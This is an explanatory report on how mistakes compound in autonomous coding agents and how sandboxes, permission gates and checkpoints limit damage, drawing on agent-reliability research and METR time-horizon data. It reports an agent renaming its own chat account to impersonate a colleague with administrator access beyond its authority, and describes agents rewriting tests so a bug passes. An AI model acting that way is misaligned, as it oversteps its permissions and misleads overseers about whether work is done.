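# How mistakes compound in autonomous coding agents, and how sandboxing limits the damage

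## What a coding agent does and where it runs

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to do software work with little or no human help. Given a task, such as fixing a bug, the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results. It continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples.

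Older coding assistants only suggested code, and a programmer decided what to do with it. An agent acts on its own suggestions, and each action builds on the last. An early mistake can therefore spoil the work that follows. A mistaken command can also damage things unrelated to the task.

### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The prompt doesn't identify the failures, so the model first outputs a request to run the project's tests. The result lists three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and the matching test file. After receiving both, it requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run, in which all three tests pass. The model writes a short message reporting this, and the work stops because the message contains no further request.

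The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, change one or run a command. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out these requests, so the model never accesses the disk directly. Anthropic's *Glossary* states, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness also builds the text that the model reads and enforces limits on the tools. According to Anthropic, when the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the result of that call and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

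Text also links one action to the next. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the harness appends each tool call and its output to the prompt, then sends the whole prompt to the model again. Codex resends the history every time instead of relying on the server to store it, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. By the time the model edits auth.ts, its prompt contains the user's request, its own earlier reasoning, the test output and both files. If the model misread the test output at the start, that misreading is also in the prompt, along with the output itself.

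This text must fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read and write in one call. Bolin points out that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. Before that happens, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process.

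Makers of coding agents use the word "turn" in conflicting ways. Anthropic counts four turns in the auth.ts example, with the edit and the second test run in the same turn. For Bolin, a turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's final reply, so the entire bug fix would be one turn. This report counts steps instead. A step is some reasoning, one action and the result that comes back. A run is the whole sequence of steps that an agent takes on one task, which research papers call a trajectory.

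Nothing in the loop checks that the closing message is true. In the auth.ts example, the tests provide that check, but its reliability depends on how good they are. Without such a check, according to Anthropic, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself." The loop also has no fixed length. Anthropic's kit for developers who build their own agents sets no default limit on turns or spending. Developers can set a limit, but a cap of two turns, for example, would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit.

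### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable computer systems have long used three terms that are narrower than "mistake", and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to agents. A fault is a possible cause of what went wrong. An error is an incorrect state, either in the files or in the assumptions the model is working from. A failure occurs when the agent doesn't deliver what it was supposed to.

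Suppose the model in the bug fix had wrongly concluded that the login code was right and the tests were wrong, and had rewritten the tests to match the code. All three tests would pass in this version too. The model's wrong conclusion is the fault. The error is the resulting state of the project, in which the tests pass despite the bug. The failure occurs when the agent hands the project back as fixed.

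An agent can complete its task and still fail. Wang and colleagues write a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the outcome the user wants, *I* is a set of conditions that must stay true, *A* is the set of actions the agent has authority to take, and *B* is its budget. The agent completes the task if *G* holds in the final state. It completes the task within the rules only if every action it took belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* held where they applied. An agent that repairs the login code but leaks a password in the process has reached *G* and still failed. A specification can also let the agent end safely without reaching *G*, by declining the task or handing it to a person. Some errors never become failures, such as a malformed tool call that the model corrects.

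The same researchers analyze a released log from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

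Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. That decision left an account with the wrong name and led the agent to believe, falsely, that Alex had received the question. The agent did not copy a repository or start a server, and it also made a change to the user directory that was outside *A*.

### Four arrangements

The loop is the same wherever an agent runs. Anthropic describes Claude Code this way, and Bolin describes a single harness that runs Codex in the terminal, the code editor and the cloud. Setups differ in where the commands execute and what they can reach. Four setups cover most current use.

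In the simplest setup, the agent is a program started in a terminal on the user's own machine, and it can do whatever the user can. Anthropic lists "any command you could run" among the things Claude Code can access. That includes every file the user can open and every service the machine is logged in to. An ordinary Claude Code session runs this way, although its actions first pass through some kind of permission check. Codex runs this way when the user passes a flag nicknamed "yolo", which switches off both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* marks the flag as not recommended. *CLI Coding Agents* (2026), an independent comparison of terminal agents by wal.sh, found no sandbox in Amazon Web Services' Kiro or the open-source OpenCode.

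A local agent in a sandbox runs on the same machine, but the operating system restricts its commands. Codex starts this way by default. According to OpenAI, Codex can read files almost anywhere in this mode, but its commands can write only inside the project folder and temporary directories and have no network access, and the agent must ask before it goes further. Google's Gemini CLI also offers a sandbox. Claude Code has one that users must turn on, and wal.sh found that it covers shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools.

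A hosted agent works on a copy of the code, in a disposable container set up for the task on a provider's servers. Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has stored, such as a password for a private package registry. The harness removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Claude Code's cloud sessions instead use a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine copies the project from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on separate servers so they never enter the machine. A hosted agent can ruin its copy of the project or push bad changes to a branch, where a person can review them before they go any further.

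A hosted agent with credentials for live systems may look identical from outside to a disposable one, but it can reach a real customer database or deployment service. One settings field can be enough to give a disposable agent this access. Codex cloud lets users store both secrets and environment variables, which are named values that programs read while they run. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex Cloud Environments* that the secrets are removed before the agent starts, while the environment variables stay readable for the whole task. A developer who stores a production database key as an environment variable instead of a secret therefore gives the agent access to that key.

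OpenAI advises developers who build on its agents to keep credentials for outside services behind a broker, a separate program that adds the credentials to approved requests after they leave the agent's environment. This protects the credentials from theft but does much less against an agent's mistakes, because a wrong request that the broker approves still goes out with valid credentials.

The makers are also giving hosted agents access to more systems. DoNews' *OpenAI升级Codex Cloud，新增浏览器与桌面操作能力* (2026), a weak source because it is a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports that Codex Cloud gained secure access to private databases on December 2, 2026. Companies can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own servers. Anthropic states that they are then responsible for isolation, outgoing network traffic and git credentials.

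"Local" and "hosted" describe a session better than they describe a product. A Claude Code user can start a cloud session from the terminal, or move a running one to a laptop, where it continues with the laptop's access. OpenAI relaunched its own cloud mode on September 30, 2026, advertising that users can close their laptops while their agents keep working (VeitB, 2026, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*).

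### How far a mistake spreads, and how much it damages

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It calls the second part the blast radius, meaning everything an agent could damage with the access it has. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. The company says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which it would have refused to do twelve months earlier. Anthropic gives no overall figure for the drop in likelihood, and it sells the product. The statement about access is easier to credit because it describes the company's own practice.

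An agent that takes hundreds of steps will make some mistakes, and the chance of harm depends a good deal on how likely each mistake is to carry over into later steps. That depends on the model, the task, the text in the context window and whether anything checks the work. The amount of damage depends mostly on what the agent can access.

The number of later steps a mistake affects is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The agent in the simulated company carried one false belief through 81 turns, and the lasting harm was a misnamed account. A single command that deletes a company's customer records could close the company, even if it never influences a second step.

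Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that its settings point to a test database and runs a command to empty every table. Given the same text, the same model is about equally likely to issue that command in all four arrangements. In Codex's default local sandbox, the command fails because it cannot reach a remote database. In a disposable container with no live keys, it can at most empty a practice copy. On a laptop with full rights, the outcome depends on what the user is logged in to. In a container that holds the production key, the command deletes the customer data.

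The separation is not perfect, because blocking a command also affects what the agent does next. The refusal enters the model's context, and the model might then notice that it has the wrong database, or it might look for another way in.

Three controls recur in these products. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, and it is enforced outside the model. A permission gate requires a person or a program to approve an action before it runs. A checkpoint is a saved state of files, a conversation or a whole machine that a user or a harness can restore.

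OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats sandboxing and approvals as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Checkpoints can undo changes afterwards, but they restore only what they saved. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that snapshots do not cover actions on remote databases, APIs (the interfaces through which programs use other services) or deployments. Changes to systems that the agent's own checkpoint does not cover are external effects. The renamed account in the simulated company was an external effect, so rewinding the agent to the moment before its mistake would have left the administrator's account under the name Alex Turner.

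## How the chance of success falls as a run gets longer

An agent that seldom goes wrong on any single step can still fail most of its long runs. The simplest estimate assumes that a task takes *n* steps and that the agent gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of getting every step right is then:

success = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that this agent's chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps. Small improvements at this level make a large difference, since an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete the same 100 steps about 90% of the time.

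The formula assumes that steps are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next, and that any error is fatal. Neither assumption holds for coding agents, which keep earlier mistakes in the context window and fix some of them. Recovery raises the chance of success above *p*ⁿ, while dependence between steps can raise or lower that chance. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the formula only as a baseline.

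### Half-lives

The number of steps is also an awkward measure of length, because two agents can take very different numbers of steps on the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and plots the agents' success rate against the time the people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the plotted curve predicts success half the time.

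Success falls as tasks get longer, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment, given that the run has not failed yet. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human work in the task. Success then decays as radioactive atoms do, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, *h*. On a task that takes a person time *t*:

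success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the same formula, *p*ⁿ, but *n* counts minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. Setting success to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. (The chance of completing three tasks in a row at 80% each is 0.8³, or 51%.) For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, and Ord judged the difference from the prediction to be within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

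Ord took the constant-hazard model's fit as indirect evidence about why agents fail. One would expect a constant hazard if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better, succeeding about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%. The gap between people and the model is therefore wider than the paper suggests.

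### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Gus Hamilton tested the idea in January 2026 by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the start without failing is less likely to fail later. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

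The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table shows how often three performers, all with a 50% horizon of one hour, would succeed on shorter and longer tasks.

| Shape *k* | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (low end for leading models) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

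For the same half-life, a lower shape parameter raises the success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones, which makes high reliability much harder to reach. With a one-hour half-life and a constant hazard, an agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With the same half-life and a shape of 0.6, that limit drops to about 3 seconds.

Ord changed position within weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on February 4, 2026, that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Ord gave little weight to the better fit of a curve with an extra parameter, because such a curve always fits at least as well. Ord was persuaded by the shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord also noted that as models improved over the years, the overall level of the hazard dropped but the shape hardly changed.

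Even so, Ord warned against relying on the curve at the extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no horizon curve, however accurately measured, can show that the hazard falls within a task. This is because a horizon curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks rather than following one task from beginning to end.

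A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, and an agent gets through each hour of them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets through each hour only 10% of the time. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent succeeds on 50% of the one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard were also constant, it would succeed on 25% of the two-hour tasks and 6% of the four-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 41% and 33%, because it still completes most of the easy ones. A single curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard doesn't fall within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

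Zhao shows that, in a standard model where each task has its own difficulty but all tasks share one within-task shape, *k*, a Weibull curve fitted across tasks puts only a lower limit on *k*. If the fitted shape is 0.6, the hazard within each task could be falling (*k* = 0.6), constant (*k* = 1) or rising (*k* = 2), because all three can produce the same curve. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty between tasks, and got a fitted shape of 0.53. So Hamilton's numbers are compatible with Ord's original hypothesis, and also with errors that compound.

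### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent several times on each task helps show how much the tasks differ in difficulty, because the runs agree more often when the tasks differ more. If an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task is a coin flip, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

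The real figures lie between the two. METR launches six runs per task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao used this agreement to measure the hazard. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty *Z* and length *t* is exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that, which is also the chance that a single run would succeed if the task were 2^(1/*k*) times as long. So one can measure how often both runs succeed at a given length, then find how much longer a task must be for a single run to succeed at the same rate. If the hazard is constant, the task must be twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, it must be more than twice as long, because the later stretch adds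 less risk than a fresh second run does. If the hazard rises, it must be less than twice as long.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for the five most capable models all lay entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard. For GPT-5, the best estimate was that passing once on a task only about 1.2 times as long was as hard as passing twice on the original. These figures compare runs from different batches because runs launched together might fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server, which would make the hazard appear to rise.

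The result is weaker in the newer release. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals on the rising side. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those with estimated times, none of the ten models had an interval on the rising side.

All of this depends on assumptions that Zhao lists and that the data cannot confirm. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent of each other, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and the success curve must have the log-logistic form that METR uses. Any conclusion about what happens during a task also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. This last assumption can't be checked with METR's data, which contain no task at two different lengths.

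Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty for AI systems changes with human time across 228 tasks. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Long tasks may be harder for agents from the first step, in which case Zhao's estimates could come out on the rising side even if errors don't compound.

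The proof is more certain than the reanalysis. Horizon curves do not show that the hazard falls within a task, so Ord's change of mind lacks the support it seemed to have. It is still unclear whether the hazard rises. Zhao suggests settling the question by giving agents progressively longer portions of the same task, running each portion repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

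### Allowing for recovery

With data on individual steps, a model doesn't have to assume that a single error makes the whole run fail. It can treat the run as a chain of correct and wrong steps, where the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was correct. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that in software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one.

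Three results follow from these numbers:

- **Length of an error streak.** After a wrong step, the next step ends the streak 59.6% of the time. The average streak therefore lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps.
- **Share of wrong steps.** In the long run, the chain must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves. If *w* is the share of wrong steps, then 0.030 × (1 − *w*) = 0.596 × *w*, which gives *w* = 4.8%.
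- **Chance of a spotless run.** The software runs averaged 28 steps. An agent that makes no mistakes faces only the 3.0% rate, so it gets through 28 steps without one 0.97²⁸ of the time, or about 43%.

If an agent got the same 4.8% of steps wrong but its errors were independent of each other, it would finish a 28-step run without an error only about 25% of the time. When errors cluster, more runs have none, and the runs that do go wrong have more of them. This is one way dependence between errors raises the chance of a perfect run above *p*ⁿ.

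In terminal tasks, which the researchers classed as computer use, the corresponding rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. By the same arithmetic, an average streak of errors lasts 2.4 steps, about 11% of steps are wrong, and an average-length run of 33 steps has no errors about 17% of the time.

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% may partly reflect differences between models and tasks, since the rates pool many of both. If agents go wrong constantly on some hard tasks and almost never on easy ones, wrong steps will tend to follow wrong steps even where neither causes the other. This is a smaller-scale version of the problem Zhao found in horizon curves. The chain also accounts for only the previous step, whereas a real agent's context window may still hold a mistake from 20 steps earlier.

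The average streak of 1.7 steps measures only how long an agent keeps making bad decisions, and the consequences can last much longer. Rahman and colleagues had annotators judge each step by what the agent knew at the time. Suppose an agent writes the wrong version number for a library into a project's settings, then makes ten edits that are all sensible for that version. An annotator could label the first step wrong and the next ten correct. The chain would return to its correct state after one step, even though all ten later edits were based on the wrong version.

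Wang and colleagues describe a model that instead tracks the state of the work. At each step, a clean run may become contaminated, meaning it now contains an error, and a contaminated run may recover or fail outright. For illustration, they set the chance of contamination at 3% per step and the chance that a contaminated run fails at 5% per step, and vary the chance of recovery.

With those two values fixed, the chance of success depends heavily on recovery. An agent that never recovers has an 11% chance of reaching step 100 without failing. If a contaminated run has a 5% chance of recovering at each step, the chance of reaching step 100 rises to 31%, and with a 45% chance of recovering, it rises to 76%. The agent introduces errors into clean work at the same rate in all three cases. Wang and colleagues associate low recovery with early errors that stay hidden, since an agent can't deliberately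 repair what it hasn't noticed. Checkpoints could reduce the work needed to recover.

### Where time horizons stand

The length of task that agents can complete grew from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. The later figure comes from METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and is for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the data that Ord used.

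METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones, which it warned could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even below that limit, the exact figures depended heavily on the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth is much better established than any single horizon.

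A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than that on the tasks they complete. They also take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write working code in one go. A longer horizon can therefore come partly from doing the same work in fewer steps, with fewer chances for error.

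A longer horizon also does not show that errors have stopped compounding, because making fewer errors is enough to lengthen it. In the *p*ⁿ model, where every error is fatal, an agent that errs on one step in 100 has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps. An agent that errs on one step in 2,700 has the same chance of finishing about 1,870. Its horizon is 27 times as long, but a single error still ends the run. Ord points out that in the constant-hazard model, too, halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability. Better recovery from errors would also lengthen horizons, but METR's success rates cannot be used to distinguish the two causes, because they record only whether each run succeeded.

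A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for unattended work. If the hazard were constant, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the limit would be under a minute and a half. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

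The gains are also concentrated in work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Outside METR's tests, an agent often has no automatic check to alert it to a mistake, so it may be less likely to recover than its time horizon suggests.

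*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark published in October, provides more direct evidence. It gives agents a series of requests that build on the same code and tests the new feature at each stage. Agents passed the next stage 70.2% of the time after passing one, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Most of this gap remained, at 72.6% against 29.0%, when the researchers controlled for project difficulty by comparing agents at the same stage of the same task and giving each such group equal weight. Differences in skill between agents may explain part of the remaining gap. Only 3.3% of the runs that ended with all the requested features in place had broken something that worked before. When agents failed a later stage, they had often built on a defect left over from an earlier one.

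## What carries a mistake from one step to the next

Five things can carry a mistake forward: the code, the text in the context window, the plan, the notes and instruction files that agents reload in later sessions, and the messages that agents send each other. The leftover defects in *FeatureArc*, for example, persisted in the code. The same mistake can be in several of the five at once, so removing it from one may not stop it.

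### The context

A wrong statement in the context can mislead the model at any later step until compaction drops it or the session ends. The model may also make new mistakes more often because its history contains mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency self-conditioning.

They isolated it with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Five of the seven models in the main test did the first turn almost perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, went wrong within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

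A wrong total at turn 10 makes the total at turn 11 wrong too, even if the model adds correctly. The researchers therefore scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score would stay level if errors were independent, but it fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose.

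Larger models handled long tasks better, but not earlier errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are many times the size of Qwen3-32B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. By contrast, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after an error-free one, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

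That is only partly reassuring for coding agents, which mostly run on thinking models. A coding agent has to refer back to its history for test results and the files it has read. Thinking may keep a model from falling into a pattern of errors, but the model may still trust a particular wrong fact in that history.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to keep only the latest turns in the context, which helped, and shorter windows helped more. This works when the task needs only the last total, but a coding agent may need an instruction from 50 steps ago. The second was to tell the model to recheck its earlier total at each turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner because the checks took up space. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

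*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) examined which part of a simple job fails. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to copy a code, add two numbers, flag any code it had seen before, and write down how many records it had processed so far. Over 20 runs the count was never wrong. Errors in flagging repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because repeats separated by 150 or 300 records can only occur late in a run, and partly because the model began to flag new codes as old. Error rates for copying and adding showed no clear change.

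The model's count was reliable only while its history was accurate. Serval changed one count in the model's past answers to make it ten too high, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When the harness gave the true count before every later message, all 20 returned to it within two steps. A single correction was less reliable. In a related test, where irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors, one correction brought 8 of 15 runs back to the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

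The reminder worked because the experimenter knew the right answer. A harness can check how many tests passed or which files changed, and could repeat those facts to the model at every step. It usually can't detect that the model has misunderstood the user's request.

Agents built on small models also often repeat a call that they have just seen fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes 83% of this effect to the text of the failed call remaining in the context, where it serves as an example to copy. The paper suggests that the harness pass on the diagnosis without the wording of the failed call.

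An error in the history can also help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type, against 47.5% of errors of a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, but some of the gap would exist without learning, because an agent that recovers once has already shown that it can handle that type of error.

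### The plan

Early in a run, the model answers questions that it may never revisit, such as which file contains the bug or what the user meant by "inactive". If it gets one wrong, each later step can follow sensibly from the last and still be wrong. For example, waiting for Alex Turner's reply was reasonable for an agent that believed Alex had received the question.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. In one example, an agent assumed every database table had a column called "created_at" and kept inventing similar names in its queries. In another, an agent kept writing queries for a database's old structure after the structure had changed.

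Some of these assumptions cause errors that give the model a reason to look again, such as when it queries a column that doesn't exist. But if it queries an existing column that is the wrong one, it gets a plausible answer and continues with its plan.

To keep a false assumption from carrying into later steps, the agent has to run a check that could prove it wrong, which takes the least effort before anything depends on the assumption. For example, listing a table's columns takes one step. Rereading the plan is a weaker check because the plan may be consistent with the false assumption. Compaction can make the mistake harder to catch if the summary keeps a conclusion but drops the output it came from, because the model then has nothing to check the conclusion against.

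### The workspace

A new session clears the context and the plan, but the files remain. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this fact. It gives agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. At every stage, the agent starts a fresh conversation with only a new specification and the code from the previous stage. Earlier stages can therefore cause mistakes only through the files.

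In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to undo it later. The specifications don't prescribe the internal design, and the agent never sees the tests.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of them though no longer a current model, passed every test at 14.8% of stages and all the tests for the newly requested features at 28.1%. So at nearly half of the stages where its new features passed their tests, it failed a test from an earlier stage. The agent could have broken something that used to work or left an old defect unfixed. The *FeatureArc* results make leftover defects the likelier explanation for many of these failures.

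The code also became harder to work with. The researchers measured how far its complexity piles up in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function *f* gets a weight:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose CC is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, and ten functions that each have 25 lines and a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67.

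Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 Python projects from GitHub. Erosion also grew five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as it did between sampled commits (saved changes) in those projects. This second comparison is looser, because a stage adds a whole feature, while the gap between two sampled commits could contain a small fix or months of work.

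The prompt test in *SlopCodeBench* counts against the simple explanation that messy code caused the later failures. A prompt that told agents to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote cleaner code without passing more stages. In most cases erosion started lower but still grew from stage to stage. *SlopCodeBench* is therefore better evidence that defects persist in files than that untidy structure produces new ones. Untidy structure may matter more in longer projects.

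Tests and configuration files carry mistakes too. If an agent rewrites a test to match a bug, as in the login example, the test will pass with the bug and fail with the correct fix in every later session.

Tidying an agent's conversation history can backfire because the files outlast the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had just saved a wrong value while filling in a grid. Another model then took over. In one version, its history included a note that identified the mistake, gave the right value and warned that the wrong one was still in place. In another, the researchers edited the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value all along. The grid still contained the wrong value in both versions.

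With the note, the new model got 66% of its next few entries right, compared with 51% when it received a note of the same length with no useful content. With the falsified history it got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. Both edits showed the model the correct value, but the falsified history also implied that nothing was left to fix. The comparison is imperfect because the note came as a message from the user, which models may give more weight to than their own past actions. Even so, a harness that removes errors from the record should either repair the files as well or tell the model what is still wrong with them.

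### Stored memory and instruction files

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. A census cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Developers rarely delete old instructions, so a line that is no longer true can introduce the same mistake into every new session.

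In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify "print" for reporting progress when every module used the logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

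Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

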